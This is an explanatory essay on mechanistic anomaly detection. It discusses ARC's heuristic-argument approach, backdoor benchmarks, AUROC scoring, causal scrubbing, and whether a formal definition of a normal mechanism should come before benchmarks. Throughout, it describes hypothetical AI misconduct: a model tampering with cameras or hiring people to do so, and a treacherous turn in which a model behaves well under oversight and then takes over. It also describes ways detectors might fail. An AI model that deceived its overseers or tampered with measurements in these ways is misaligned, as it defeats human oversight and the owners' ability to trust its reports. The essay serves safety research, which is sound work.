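# Should benchmarks for mechanistic anomaly detection wait for a formal definition of a normal mechanism?

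## The detection task and the dispute about order

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a line of AI safety research that aims to flag outputs a model produces for unusual internal reasons, even when the outputs themselves look fine. An output is a mechanistic anomaly if the internal mechanism that produced it differs from the one behind the model's behaviour on a reference set of inputs. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on theory. Other researchers have since built detectors and standard tests, called benchmarks, for comparing them. Nobody has yet found an accepted formal definition of a normal mechanism, which raises the question of whether the definition should come first or useful tests can come before it.

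### Two motivating cases

ARC's usual example is a vault that holds a diamond, with several cameras pointed at it. An AI model predicts what the cameras will record after any given sequence of actions, and the owner picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Usually a diamond on camera means a diamond in the vault. But some actions tamper with the cameras so that they still show a diamond after a robber has taken it, and an owner who sees only footage cannot tell those actions from good ones. This general problem is called measurement tampering, which means making the measurements look good when the thing they measure is not. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asked how to get such a model to report what it "knows" about events off screen. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), Xu called the diamond a metaphor for a human who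 is happy, healthy and alive.

The 2022 proposal was to ask why the diamond appears on camera. Ordinarily, the explanation is roughly that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so one frame matches the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage looks the same, but that explanation no longer applies because the atoms in front of the camera have changed. A detector would need to register that the usual explanation had failed, but it would not need any information about fakes or robbers.

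The other case is the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well while people oversee it and acts harmfully once it expects to succeed. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning when it is strong enough. Good behaviour in testing is poor evidence against a treacherous turn, since an AI planning one would also behave well.

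Filan described a simplified case to Xu in which an AI follows the same plan every day, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Xu supposed that training stops at day 40 and that the developers then use the model until day 60. Any accurate explanation of why the model behaved well in training has to include a step such as "the check for day 50 always came out the same way". On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer holds. The detector can then raise an alarm without knowing what the model is about to do, and the developers can take the model offline and retrain it. Christiano granted that in some high-stakes situations a shutdown would not be enough.

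Researchers had tended to treat these two cases as separate problems. Xu hoped they were more closely related, because in both, the mechanism that selects the model's actions differs from the one that selected them during training.

### The parts of the task

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, gave the task a standard form. It involves a model, in practice a neural network; a trusted set of inputs, on which the model's mechanism is assumed to be normal; and an untrusted set of inputs, which the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. The detector's builder has the model, the trusted set and sometimes the untrusted inputs, but no labels showing which untrusted inputs are anomalous. With labels, the task would become ordinary supervised learning, where one trains a classifier on examples of both kinds. Nobody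 expects to have labelled examples of a treacherous turn in advance.

The task depends on the assumption that the trusted set is clean. In the vault example, that set might be footage from days when the owner went in and checked. In his interview with Filan, Xu asked how anyone would know that the set was clean for a capable AI that acts in the world. He called the question complicated and offered only a tentative idea.

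ARC's notation is slightly more general. Let f be the model combined with some property of its output, such as "the diamond appears safe", so that f gives a number for each input. Let D be the trusted set and E[f] the average of f over D. For a new input x′, the question is how much of the difference f(x′) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that make f vary on D, and how much from new ones. The word "reasons" has no precise meaning here, although every symbol does.

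Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from the older problem of finding unusual inputs. A factory can pull out widgets whose measurements lie several standard deviations from the average, and a bank can do much the same with payments. In the mechanistic version, the unusual thing is how the model handles the input, which can be normal even when the input is strange. Xu's example is a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any it saw in training. If it adds them with the same algorithm, the detector should not flag them. Day 50 is an example of the reverse, because it looks almost exactly like day 49 but has an abnormal mechanism. Christiano offered a more harmless case from language models, in which a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. The model may write the wrong answer because it does not have the right one, or because the character would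 not know it. If the first reason applies to every trusted story, a story to which the second applies is a mechanistic anomaly, though nothing about the text is odd.

The difficulty of the detection task depends heavily on how far the untrusted inputs may drift from the trusted ones. Xu argued that if both come from the same source, a detector can flag every mechanism it has not seen before without raising too many false alarms. Anything that happens much more often than once in a million cases would probably have appeared in a million trusted samples, so the false alarm rate should be around one in a million. That estimate seems optimistic, because it holds for a single rare mechanism and false alarms from many such mechanisms add up. If a model had ten thousand harmless mechanisms, each active on its own in one case per million, a trusted set of a million samples would miss more than a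 third of them. Together, the missed mechanisms would cause nearly four false alarms per thousand cases.

The problem gets worse when the source changes. Xu's example was a model trained only on data from before 2023 that is then given a date in 2024. Some internal check on the year changes value for the first time, as the check for day 50 did, even though nothing is wrong.

### What a benchmark adds

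A benchmark fixes a model, a trusted set and an untrusted set, and adds labels that are used for scoring but withheld from the detector. The builders have these labels because they planted the anomaly themselves. They often use a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, illustrated the idea with an image classifier that answers "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it contains a small checkerboard pattern. Whoever added the pattern knows which pictures contain it, and so can label them without a theory of mechanisms.

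Such a label records what was in the input. It is evidence about the mechanism only if the training worked. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. They excluded several combinations of model and dataset in which the model never learned the difference, since there was no anomaly to detect.

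With labels in hand one can compute a score. The usual one is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simpler reading than its name: it is the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector assigns these invented suspicion scores to six cases:

| Case | True label | Suspicion score |
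|---|---|---|
| 1 | anomalous | 0.9 |
| 2 | normal | 0.7 |
| 3 | anomalous | 0.6 |
| 4 | anomalous | 0.4 |
| 5 | normal | 0.3 |
| 6 | normal | 0.1 |

Three anomalous and three normal cases make nine pairs. Case 1 outranks all three normal cases. Cases 3 and 4 each outrank cases 5 and 6 but lose to case 2. The detector gets seven pairs of nine right, an AUROC of about 0.78. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

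Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it lets researchers compare detectors whose raw scores are on different scales without choosing an alarm threshold. Anyone who uses the detector still has to choose one. In this example, flagging scores of 0.4 and above catches all three anomalies but also flags one normal case, while flagging scores of 0.8 and above produces no false positives but misses two anomalies. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. A detector that flags every anomaly and 1 percent of normal cases has an AUROC of at least 0.99, but if one case in a million is anomalous, it will raise about ten thousand false alarms for each real anomaly.

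Scores also depend on what data the detector can use. An offline detector has access to all the untrusted cases at once, without labels. An online detector learns only from the trusted set and judges each case as it arrives. The offline detector has an advantage because similar anomalies may form a cluster among the untrusted cases, whereas an online detector can only measure how far each case lies from the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues wrote that offline detection suits a developer who is content to collect bad episodes and reduce their number over time, while online detection corresponds to catching the behaviour the first time it occurs, as a treacherous turn would require. Their detectors did modestly worse online.

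### Who wants which order

In a definition-first approach, researchers formally define a normal mechanism and then build tests, while in a benchmark-first approach, they build tests from clear examples and let a definition follow. The researchers discussed here disagree about where to put effort and how much to trust a benchmark score while there is no formal definition. None of them takes the strict definition-first position that everyone should hold off on benchmarks until one exists.

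The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been closest to the view that a definition should come first, judging by its choice of work. In 2022 about a third of its research went into formalising what an explanation is, using heuristic arguments (formal derivations that can be overturned and that treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to). Another third went into how to detect anomalies once such explanations exist. But Christiano also wrote in the ARC post that he was "very excited about empirical work", which might clarify the theory or produce something practical for large networks. He suggested three kinds of experiment: backdoored models, ordinary models that reach the same output by two different routes, and toy worlds that imitate the vault, one of them a grid with a diamond that a robot can push around. ARC was itself using a special case of backdoor detection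 to work out its theory, so it had a test problem before it had a definition.

Xu sounded more doubtful a year later. He told Filan that simple methods such as retraining or fine-tuning a model already do well on the available problems, which makes it hard to tell whether empirical work is making progress, although he would not expect these methods to work in harder settings. This is the closest any of these authors comes to arguing that theory should come first. But in the same answer, he also wanted interpretability researchers to care more about applications like anomaly detection.

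Jenner and colleagues are closer to the other side of the dispute. They offered their programme of harder benchmarks and better detectors "as a complement" to ARC's theory. They conceded that what counts as an anomaly currently rests on intuitive judgement, and that finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem. They hoped that a standard collection of examples might partly make up for the lack of a definition, but said that a crisper definition "would certainly be helpful" and might well come from theoretical work. They also worried that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for the realistic cases nobody can test yet.

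More recent empirical papers go ahead without settling the matter. Keenan and colleagues write that the trusted set itself "serves to define" normal behaviour. This is enough to run an experiment, but it leaves open what makes two mechanisms the same. Johnston and colleagues called their experiments exploratory and thought high-stakes use would probably need advances in evaluation as well as detection.

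A researcher who held off on benchmarks today would be waiting for a definition that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has largely set aside while it works on an earlier step. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, speaking for himself, wrote that nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. He described it as an optional ingredient of ARC's plan that is mostly on the back burner, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by the center's returning executive director, explains why ARC set this work aside. ARC is betting that it can find mechanistic explanations of what networks do, and the director puts the odds of success below even. It has recently spent little time on how to use such explanations to reward a model for producing a result by the right causes,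 because finding the explanations is probably the bottleneck.

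## What a formal definition of a normal mechanism would say

A formal definition of a normal mechanism would let researchers calculate how much of f(x′) − E[f], in the notation of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), comes from normal reasons. The definition needs an explanation, π, of the model's behaviour on the trusted set D, and a rule for calculating how much of the behaviour on the new input x′ that explanation covers.

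The calculation is easy if the model's parts are added together. Suppose f is the sum of two internal quantities, g and h. Across the trusted set, g varies around an average of 10, while h is always 0, like the check for day 50. On a new input, g is 11 and h is 4, so f is 15, which is 5 above its average. Of that deviation, g contributes 1 and h contributes 4, so normal reasons account for a fifth of it. Real networks multiply and recombine their internal quantities, so the deviation can't be divided this way. ARC describes its goal as a nonlinear form of attribution.

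ARC also wants the explanation to be mechanistic, which means that it refers only to the weights and the distribution of inputs. ARC calls it teleological to explain that the model predicts a steady diamond because its developers trained it to match real footage, and real diamonds stay where they are. It sets this kind of explanation aside because, once training is over, the weights alone determine what the model does with an input. Two models trained on the same footage may need very different mechanistic explanations. A simple model might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic items with stable properties. A more complex model might simulate physics, so that the steady diamond is a remote consequence of how light reflects off atoms.

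### Why a proof asks too much

The most rigorous explanation would be a mathematical proof that the weights produce the behaviour. ARC does not expect to find one. It doubts that anyone could prove even that a diamond in a model's physics simulation will probably still be there at the next moment.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) argue in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that proof is harder than estimation. An estimate only has to reflect the patterns someone has noticed so far, but a proof has to rule out every other pattern and coincidence. In one of their examples, 15 balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, and the task is to estimate the probability that most of them are on the left half after 20 seconds. Treating the balls as independent reduces the problem from 60 variables to four and gives an answer extremely close to one half. Proving that such an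 estimate is accurate is harder, because the same method would fail badly on a physical system that gives rise to complex life. For large systems, a proof would therefore have to show, in effect, that life is unlikely to evolve in them.

A proof that a behaviour occurs may not explain why it occurs. For example, if a circuit with n yes-or-no inputs always outputs 1, trying all 2ⁿ inputs would prove this, given enough time, but it would remain just as puzzling that every input gives 1. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a good explanation should make the behaviour unsurprising without being too long. Their rough formula for an explanation's quality is the logarithm of the behaviour's probability given the explanation, minus the explanation's length. They think this exact formula is wrong, but that something more sophisticated along the same lines might work.

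Random sampling avoids the work of a proof. If the circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always does. In one respect this is better evidence than a heuristic argument, because the tester cannot have overlooked a key consideration. But sampling works just as well on a circuit deliberately scrambled to be impossible to follow, so it doesn't show why the circuit outputs 1. A detector needs to use that reason, because a record of 40 good days doesn't include an explanation that day 50 could contradict.

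Christiano and colleagues call sampling "inductive" and say they want "deductive" estimates, which work forward from the definition of the circuit. They cannot define the difference formally. Banning randomness doesn't capture it, because a fixed list of random-looking test inputs would give much the same estimate and no more insight. This is a problem for anomaly detection because they also say that telling real diamonds from tampered cameras requires a deductive estimator.

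### Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

A heuristic argument keeps the step-by-step form of a proof but gives up its certainty, because it presumes independence where a proof would have to establish how two quantities are related. In symbols, the default guess for the average of a product is the product of the averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

This is the presumption of independence. Mathematicians often use it, for example to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N, so the first guess is that x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln N)². Someone may then notice that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The first guess for x and x + 1 would be the same, but it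 falls to almost zero once someone notices that one of the two numbers must be even.

In the vault example, let X be 1 when the first camera shows a diamond and 0 when it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the second camera. Suppose each camera shows a diamond 90 percent of the time. With no further information, the estimate that both show one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Now suppose we learn that both cameras film the same diamond, so they always agree. X and Y then have a covariance (the amount by which the average of the product exceeds the product of the averages) of 0.09, and the corrected estimate is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. This correction adds an explanation to the argument, because it is based on the common cause that makes the cameras agree. If the cameras agree on a new input because someone has fed both of them the same false picture, they agree for a reason that isn't part of the argument.

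To make such reasoning formal, Christiano and colleagues look for a program that they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. This resembles how a proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. The estimator does not search for arguments of its own, so the quality of its guesses depends on the arguments it receives.

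*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of these twenty roots. Without any arguments, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should change the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second digit is 4 should bring it back to 90. After all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate reaches the true sum, 78.

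The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. It should get constants right, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs. For example, given a proof that a quantity cannot be negative, it should never return a negative estimate. Irrelevant arguments should not change its estimate, nor should repeating or reordering the relevant ones. The last property is the presumption of independence. The paper states this property and the one about irrelevant arguments only informally, and in 2022 the authors knew of no estimator that had all six.

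The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The requirement is then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

In the example with the digits, an estimator that has seen no proofs should predict that its estimate will still be 90 after the first proof. If a rise were predictable, the estimate should already be higher. This matters for detection because a predictable error would show up on new inputs as behaviour that π does not cover, and the detector might wrongly flag it as a new mechanism.

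Even a perfect estimator can give a misleading estimate if someone chooses its arguments to push the result in one direction. The first proof in the example was correct but moved the estimate away from 78, and a person who presented only the proofs about high digits could move it much further. Christiano and colleagues show that letting two opposing sides take turns presenting arguments doesn't help in some cases. So the definition would also depend on how people find π. A search that favours explanations under which the model looks normal could produce a misleading explanation from valid steps.

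### Covariance and cumulant propagation

Covariance propagation is a simple working example of these ideas. It applies to circuits that only add and multiply, and whose inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and variance 1. The crudest method tracks only averages, adding them at each addition and multiplying them at each multiplication. It fails even for the square of one input z, where it estimates 0 × 0 = 0 but the true average of z² is 1.

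Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of intermediate quantities varies together. At a multiplication, it adds the covariance of the two factors to the product of their averages. Christiano and colleagues use the product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) as an illustration. The factors have averages of 0 and 1, so tracking averages alone gives 0. But both factors contain z₂, which gives them a covariance of 1. Adding this gives an estimate of 1, which is exact.

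Tracking every pair is slow in a large circuit. A faster version tracks only the pairs on a list, called the argument π, and treats all other covariances as 0. This gives a definite meaning to phrases that sounded vague in the vault story. The explanation of why the product averages 1 is the covariance that comes from the shared z₂, and removing it from the list drops the estimate to 0. We can also check whether the explanation covers a particular input. If z₁ is 5 and z₂ is 0, the product is 5, well above its average, but none of that comes from the shared z₂, so the output is high for a different reason.

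Some relationships among variables don't show up in any pair of them. Let X and Y be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Any two of the three are independent, yet XYZ always equals 1. Cumulants measure this kind of joint effect. The first cumulant of a quantity is its average, the cumulant of two quantities is their covariance, and the cumulant of three is what remains of the average of their product after subtracting the contributions of the single averages and the pairs. For X, Y and Z it is 1. Cumulant propagation also carries these higher cumulants through the circuit, again keeping only those on a chosen list and setting the rest to 0.

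The method has five of the six desired properties but does not respect proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z. The covariance of X and Z is not on the list, so the method sets it to 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, which is impossible for a square, and an explanation that implies this is a poor basis for judging whether anything else is normal. A more sensible guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. This repair is easy here, but for higher cumulants Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown.

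### The detection rule

Suppose that someone has found an explanation π, and that it breaks up into separate reasons. The detector does not know which of them are good. In the vault, say, the model has four reasons to predict that the diamond will appear on camera, and on the trusted set they have these shares:

| Reason why the diamond appears on camera | Share on the trusted set |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.60 |
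| A guard turns the robber away | 0.30 |
| The lock holds | 0.095 |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.005 |

The detector receives the four mechanisms and their shares, but not their descriptions. Tampering can appear on the list even if the trusted set contains no real case of it, because the model may still give it some probability.

The people who assembled the trusted set took enough care to be confident that all the bad reasons together account for at most a small fraction ε of the behaviour on it. The Alignment Research Center therefore calls a sub-explanation (a selection of the reasons in π) "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of that behaviour. The score of a new input is the smallest fraction of its behaviour that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for, and an input with a low score is flagged as anomalous.

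Taking the minimum makes the rule cautious. If the bad reasons have a share of at most ε, then the full set of good reasons has a share of at least 1 − ε, so it is one of the plausibly good selections. The minimum therefore cannot be higher than the fraction that the good reasons account for, and an input that rests wholly on bad reasons must score 0. An input that rests on a mechanism π leaves out altogether also scores 0, which is a drawback when that mechanism is a clever new way of protecting the diamond.

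If ε is 0.01, a plausibly good selection has to account for 0.99 of the behaviour, so it can leave out tampering but none of the other three. An input on which the diamond appears because of the lock scores 1, since every plausibly good selection includes the lock. An input on which it appears because of tampering scores 0, since the selection without tampering accounts for none of the effect. If half of the effect came from the lock and half from tampering, the score would be 0.5.

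The result depends on ε. At 0.004, no reason is small enough to leave out, so tampering passes as normal. At 0.1, the lock can be left out too, and the detector would flag a tenth of ordinary cases, assuming each case depends on a single reason. ε has to be larger than the share of the bad reasons and smaller than the share of the rarest good one, and such a value may not exist.

Now suppose the diamond appears on camera for a thousand different harmless reasons, each with a share of 0.001. With ε still at 0.01, a plausibly good selection can leave out any ten of them. If each input depends on only one reason, some selection leaves that reason out, so every ordinary input scores 0 and the detector flags it. The detector does better when an input depends on many reasons. If twenty contribute equally, the worst selection removes ten and the score is 0.5, and if all thousand contribute equally,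 the score is 0.99.

ARC describes the same problem with a billion equal factors and an ε of one in a billion, and considers it "extremely manageable". One remedy is a smaller ε. Another is to have the AI produce a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they normally do, so that it doesn't rely on a single rare one. The smaller ε looks hard to justify by measurement. If inspectors check n randomly chosen cases and find no tampering, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of tampering is below about 3/n. To justify an ε below 0.001, they would have to inspect about 3,000 cases, and for one in a billion, about three billion.

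In the example, the outcome also depends on how finely the reasons are divided. "Nobody tries to steal it" has a share of 0.60. If it is split into 600 equal versions, one for each kind of uneventful night, each has a share of 0.001, and a detector with an ε of 0.01 flags them all, even though the model hasn't changed. Filan raised the opposite worry with Mark Xu, that the reasons could be described too generally. At a very general level, a person who learns chess after other board games is reasoning in the same way as before. But at that level, an AI that is always waiting until it can take over is also doing the same thing every day, including the day it acts. Xu called the objection extremely valid. A finished definition would have to specify the level of detail. Covariance propagation does so in a narrow setting, where the terms come from the structure of the circuit.

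The definition must also restrict which selections count. ARC wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum, not training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. Otherwise someone could take all four reasons in the vault and add "except on this input". That selection accounts for essentially all of the behaviour on the trusted set and none of it on the new input, so every input would score 0, however the model works. ARC's post instead says that one could always find a plausibly good reason that does explain the given case, but because the rule takes a minimum, the selection that leaves the case out decides the score.

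### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is another candidate for π besides heuristic arguments. The Alignment Research Center considers it a plausible formalisation of "explanation" but expects it to run into similar difficulties.

In causal scrubbing, an explanation is a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and which features of the input each part responds to. Researchers test it by swapping activations in ways that should not change the behaviour if the hypothesis is right. If a part supposedly responds only to whether the diamond is in the vault, they can replace its activations on one input where the diamond is there with its activations on another. They then measure how much of the original behaviour remains. To detect anomalies, they would make the same swaps on a new input.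 A hypothesis that fits the trusted set might leave out the part of the model that represents tampered cameras. On an input with tampering, the scrubbed model would then predict an empty stand while the real model still predicts a diamond, and the detector would flag the input as anomalous because the two predictions differ.

The test can reward a false hypothesis. In an example from Redwood, a model solves puzzles in an easy mode and a hard mode. In hard mode, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the model abstains and gets 0. Suppose a false hypothesis is that the model answers hard puzzles correctly. The test replaces each hard puzzle with one that is equivalent under the hypothesis, and half of the replacements are easy puzzles that the model guessed right. These count as correct answers in hard mode, so the scrubbed model averages 5 points on puzzles where the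 real one gets 0. The hypothesis adds information that the model never had. A hypothesis can also look better than it is if it omits one part that helps and another that hurts, because the two omissions cancel out.

In a related approach called causal abstraction, researchers write down a small causal model of the computation and match each of its variables to a part of the network. If a network adds three numbers, the small model might add the first two and then add the third. To test this, they run the network on an input where the first two numbers sum to 7, copy the internal values matched to that sum into a run where the third number is 2, and check that the output is 9. A mechanistic anomaly would be a new input on which the network stops following the small model.

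Researchers can already run both kinds of test on real networks, whereas nobody has found the estimator, and this gives the tests a considerable advantage. But someone usually has to propose the hypothesis first, and in practice it tends to be one that people can understand. A heuristic argument only has to be checkable by a machine. This difference matters if some models work in ways that people can't understand at all, which Christiano and colleagues think is possible. Neither method settles what counts as a single reason, so neither would supply the detection rule on its own.

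### What a benchmark builder would gain

A builder who plants a backdoor knows which inputs contain the trigger, but has to infer that the model handles them by a different mechanism. With a finished definition, the builder could calculate whether it does. An input with the trigger would count as anomalous only if the normal reasons accounted for little of the model's behaviour on it. If they accounted for much of it, because the model had learned to handle the trigger by its ordinary mechanism, the builder could relabel the input or remove it. Johnston and colleagues had to make this kind of decision indirectly when they excluded models that had not learned the planted difference. The definition could also supply labels where nobody has planted anything, for instance when an ordinary language model reaches the same answer by two routes.

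The builder could also partly check the trusted set. The explanation would list the mechanisms active on the set and the share of it that each accounts for, so inspectors could concentrate on the rare ones. Someone would still have to look at the cases to judge which mechanisms are bad, and then choose ε based on that judgement.

Third, a formal definition would let builders measure a benchmark's difficulty. At present a low score can mean that the detector is weak or that the task is impossible. In the case with a thousand equal reasons, even a detector that applied the rule perfectly would give every input a score of 0, so its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. A builder who knew this could report how close each detector comes to the best achievable score. Builders could also compare the difficulty of different benchmarks. Other things being equal, a benchmark is easier if normal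 reasons account for none of the behaviour on the anomalous inputs than if they account for nine tenths of it.

All of this requires an explanation of the particular model in the benchmark, which a definition of "explanation" does not provide. ARC treats finding explanations as a separate step, and wrote in 2022 that there was a good chance it would be impossible. At first, builders could probably use the definition only on models small enough for someone to work out π, such as circuits where covariance propagation is accurate. For larger models, they would still have to rely on knowing what they had planted.

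## Whether the definition would pick out the dangerous cases

With a formal definition, developers could identify which inputs a model handles by a new mechanism, but they want to know which inputs lead to harm. Waiting for the definition makes sense only if these two sets of inputs roughly coincide. They can differ, since a model may do something harmless in a way nobody has seen before, or something harmful through a mechanism that was there all along. Some of the hard cases come from ARC's own staff, and others from David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

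### A clever new defence

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. On a new input a thief does try, and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is now safe for a reason that accounted for almost none of its safety on the trusted set. A detector that may leave out reasons that contributed so little will leave this one out and raise an alarm, as it would for tampering. The Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2022 and considered it much more severe than false alarms on familiar kinds of input.

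Mark Xu illustrated the worry to Filan with a meteor about to hit Earth. Everyone wants the AI to deflect it, which requires doing something unprecedented. But an AI that uses the distraction to start a rebellion is also doing something unprecedented. Filan added a case in which the devil turns up and the AI can keep the diamond safe only by playing chess against him. Xu agreed that chess would probably be a different mechanism if the AI had only ever protected the diamond by building walls.

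Xu's answer was to ask a narrower question. The diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is there, but it may be there for any reason at all, chess included. ARC doesn't think this can work with a single sensor, because many events lead up to the reading and nothing marks one of them as "the diamond is safe". It might work with two. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. Both sensors can then look right in three ways:

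- Nobody tries to steal the diamond, so it is safe, and both sensors register it.
- The AI's defence stops a thief, so the diamond is safe, and both sensors register it.
- A thief takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors.

The proposal is to look for the latest common cause of the two readings. If the diamond is still in the vault, that cause is the safe diamond, whether or not anyone had to defend it. If a thief has tampered with the sensors, the readings have no such cause. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the idea to a much simpler world, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. In an example from the 2022 post, one sensor detects a live cell and another, 50 rows and 50 columns away, detects one 200 steps later, because the same glider has passed both. Two separate gliders that happened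 to pass the sensors at those times would produce the same readings.

Xu explained to Filan how a detector could use this. Like two cameras that film the same diamond, the sensors agree far more often than independent ones would. If they also misfire together in one case in a thousand, an explanation that ignores these double misfires loses almost nothing on the trusted set. But it fails completely on an input where someone has made both sensors misfire on purpose.

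The revised rule therefore looks for a sub-explanation that explains nearly all of the sensors' agreement on the trusted set. On the new input, this sub-explanation must explain each sensor's reading separately, but as little as possible of the agreement between them. With tampering, it can keep "tampering makes the camera look right" and "tampering makes the plate look right" while dropping the link that makes them look right together. With the clever defence, it needs the step "the defence keeps the diamond safe" to explain even the camera reading. It also has to keep "a safe diamond makes the sensors agree" to explain the agreement on the trusted set. Together, those two steps explain the agreement on the new input, so the defence passes.

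| What happens | Original rule | Two-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | normal | normal |
| The AI's defence stops a thief | anomalous | normal |
| A thief tampers with both sensors | anomalous | anomalous |

Filan objected that a competent AI that wants both sensors to show a diamond is itself a common cause of their doing so. Xu replied that "the AI wanted it" is not a detailed enough explanation, and that the explanation must include how the AI's action affected each sensor, though he admitted that he found this area confusing. So the rule depends on how finely one divides the reasons, which the definition would have to specify anyway. The rule also has trouble with better sensors. Xu expected that if the owner added a sixth camera to a set of five, the AI would ignore it until someone provided a new trusted set that included it.

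ARC mostly set the two-sensor rule aside until it knew more about how explanations would work. Christiano, now its executive director, wrote in the comments under *Returning to ARC* that his thoughts on pointing to a hidden cause such as the diamond were "far from a complete story".

### Nanobots and drills

Matolcsi's version of the clever defence is harder to classify. A thief sends in a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and nothing like them appears in the trusted set. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone could draw a boundary that counts this defence as normal and tampering as anomalous.

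The two-sensor rule might let the nanobots through, since both sensors end up reading yes because the diamond is there. But ARC's own account of the normal reason makes this less certain. In the 2022 post, a thief's swap of the diamond for an atom-for-atom copy still counts as an anomaly. Diamonds normally look the same from one moment to the next because small disturbances don't change them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance engineered to leave no trace. A battle that lifts the diamond and drops it again is also a huge disturbance, so a definition strict enough to catch the swap could well catch the heroic defence too.

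Matolcsi expects a false alarm whenever the thief brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC thought it would take something more outlandish. He wasn't sure that this was a real disagreement, because nobody had anything close to a working algorithm. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, said false positives were among the objections he took most seriously, but that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them. Hilton's own case for the research relies less on anomaly detection, which he treats as a way of testing and refining the plan. He thinks a formal account of explanations that works on neural networks would probably be useful for something.

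The dispute about drills is partly empirical. A benchmark could include harmless cases that become steadily stranger and measure how soon each detector starts raising false alarms. This would show whether existing detectors behave more as Matolcsi expects or more as his colleagues expect, though not how an ideal definition would classify these cases.

### Half-finished tampering

Another of ARC's proposals for telling tampering from a strange but honest defence, as Matolcsi describes it, relies on half-finished tampering producing contradictory footage. If half of the actions in an honest defence of the diamond were deleted, the AI might no longer lock the door, and a thief might get in. The cameras would then all show an empty vault. But if an AI planned to doctor two cameras and the part of its plan that deals with one of them were deleted, one camera would show a diamond and the other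 wouldn't. A detector could use the predictive model to predict what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and raise an alarm if any part led to contradictory footage.

Matolcsi thinks this is clever and might be useful in some cases, but nobody knows how to do it in a principled way. Deleting sentences from a plan in English is easy, but a capable AI may write its plan in a form that people can't read, which makes it unclear what counts as a part. One could delete pieces crudely or add noise to the AI's activations. He considers such experiments very promising, but he doesn't see what they have to do with heuristic arguments. If he is right, researchers can run them without a definition, so they are no reason to wait for one.

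The number of partial plans is also a problem, since it doubles with each added action. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion partial plans. Matolcsi is less worried about this, because an efficient search could probably avoid checking them all.

A more serious difficulty arises if the AI hires people to do the tampering. Deleting half of its plan then usually means they do either the whole job or none of it, and the footage is consistent both ways. To catch this, the detector would have to delete steps from the explanation of why the plan works, such as "the people will doctor the second camera". But the explanation of an honest defence also has steps, such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi doesn't know whether the footage would become incoherent without that step.

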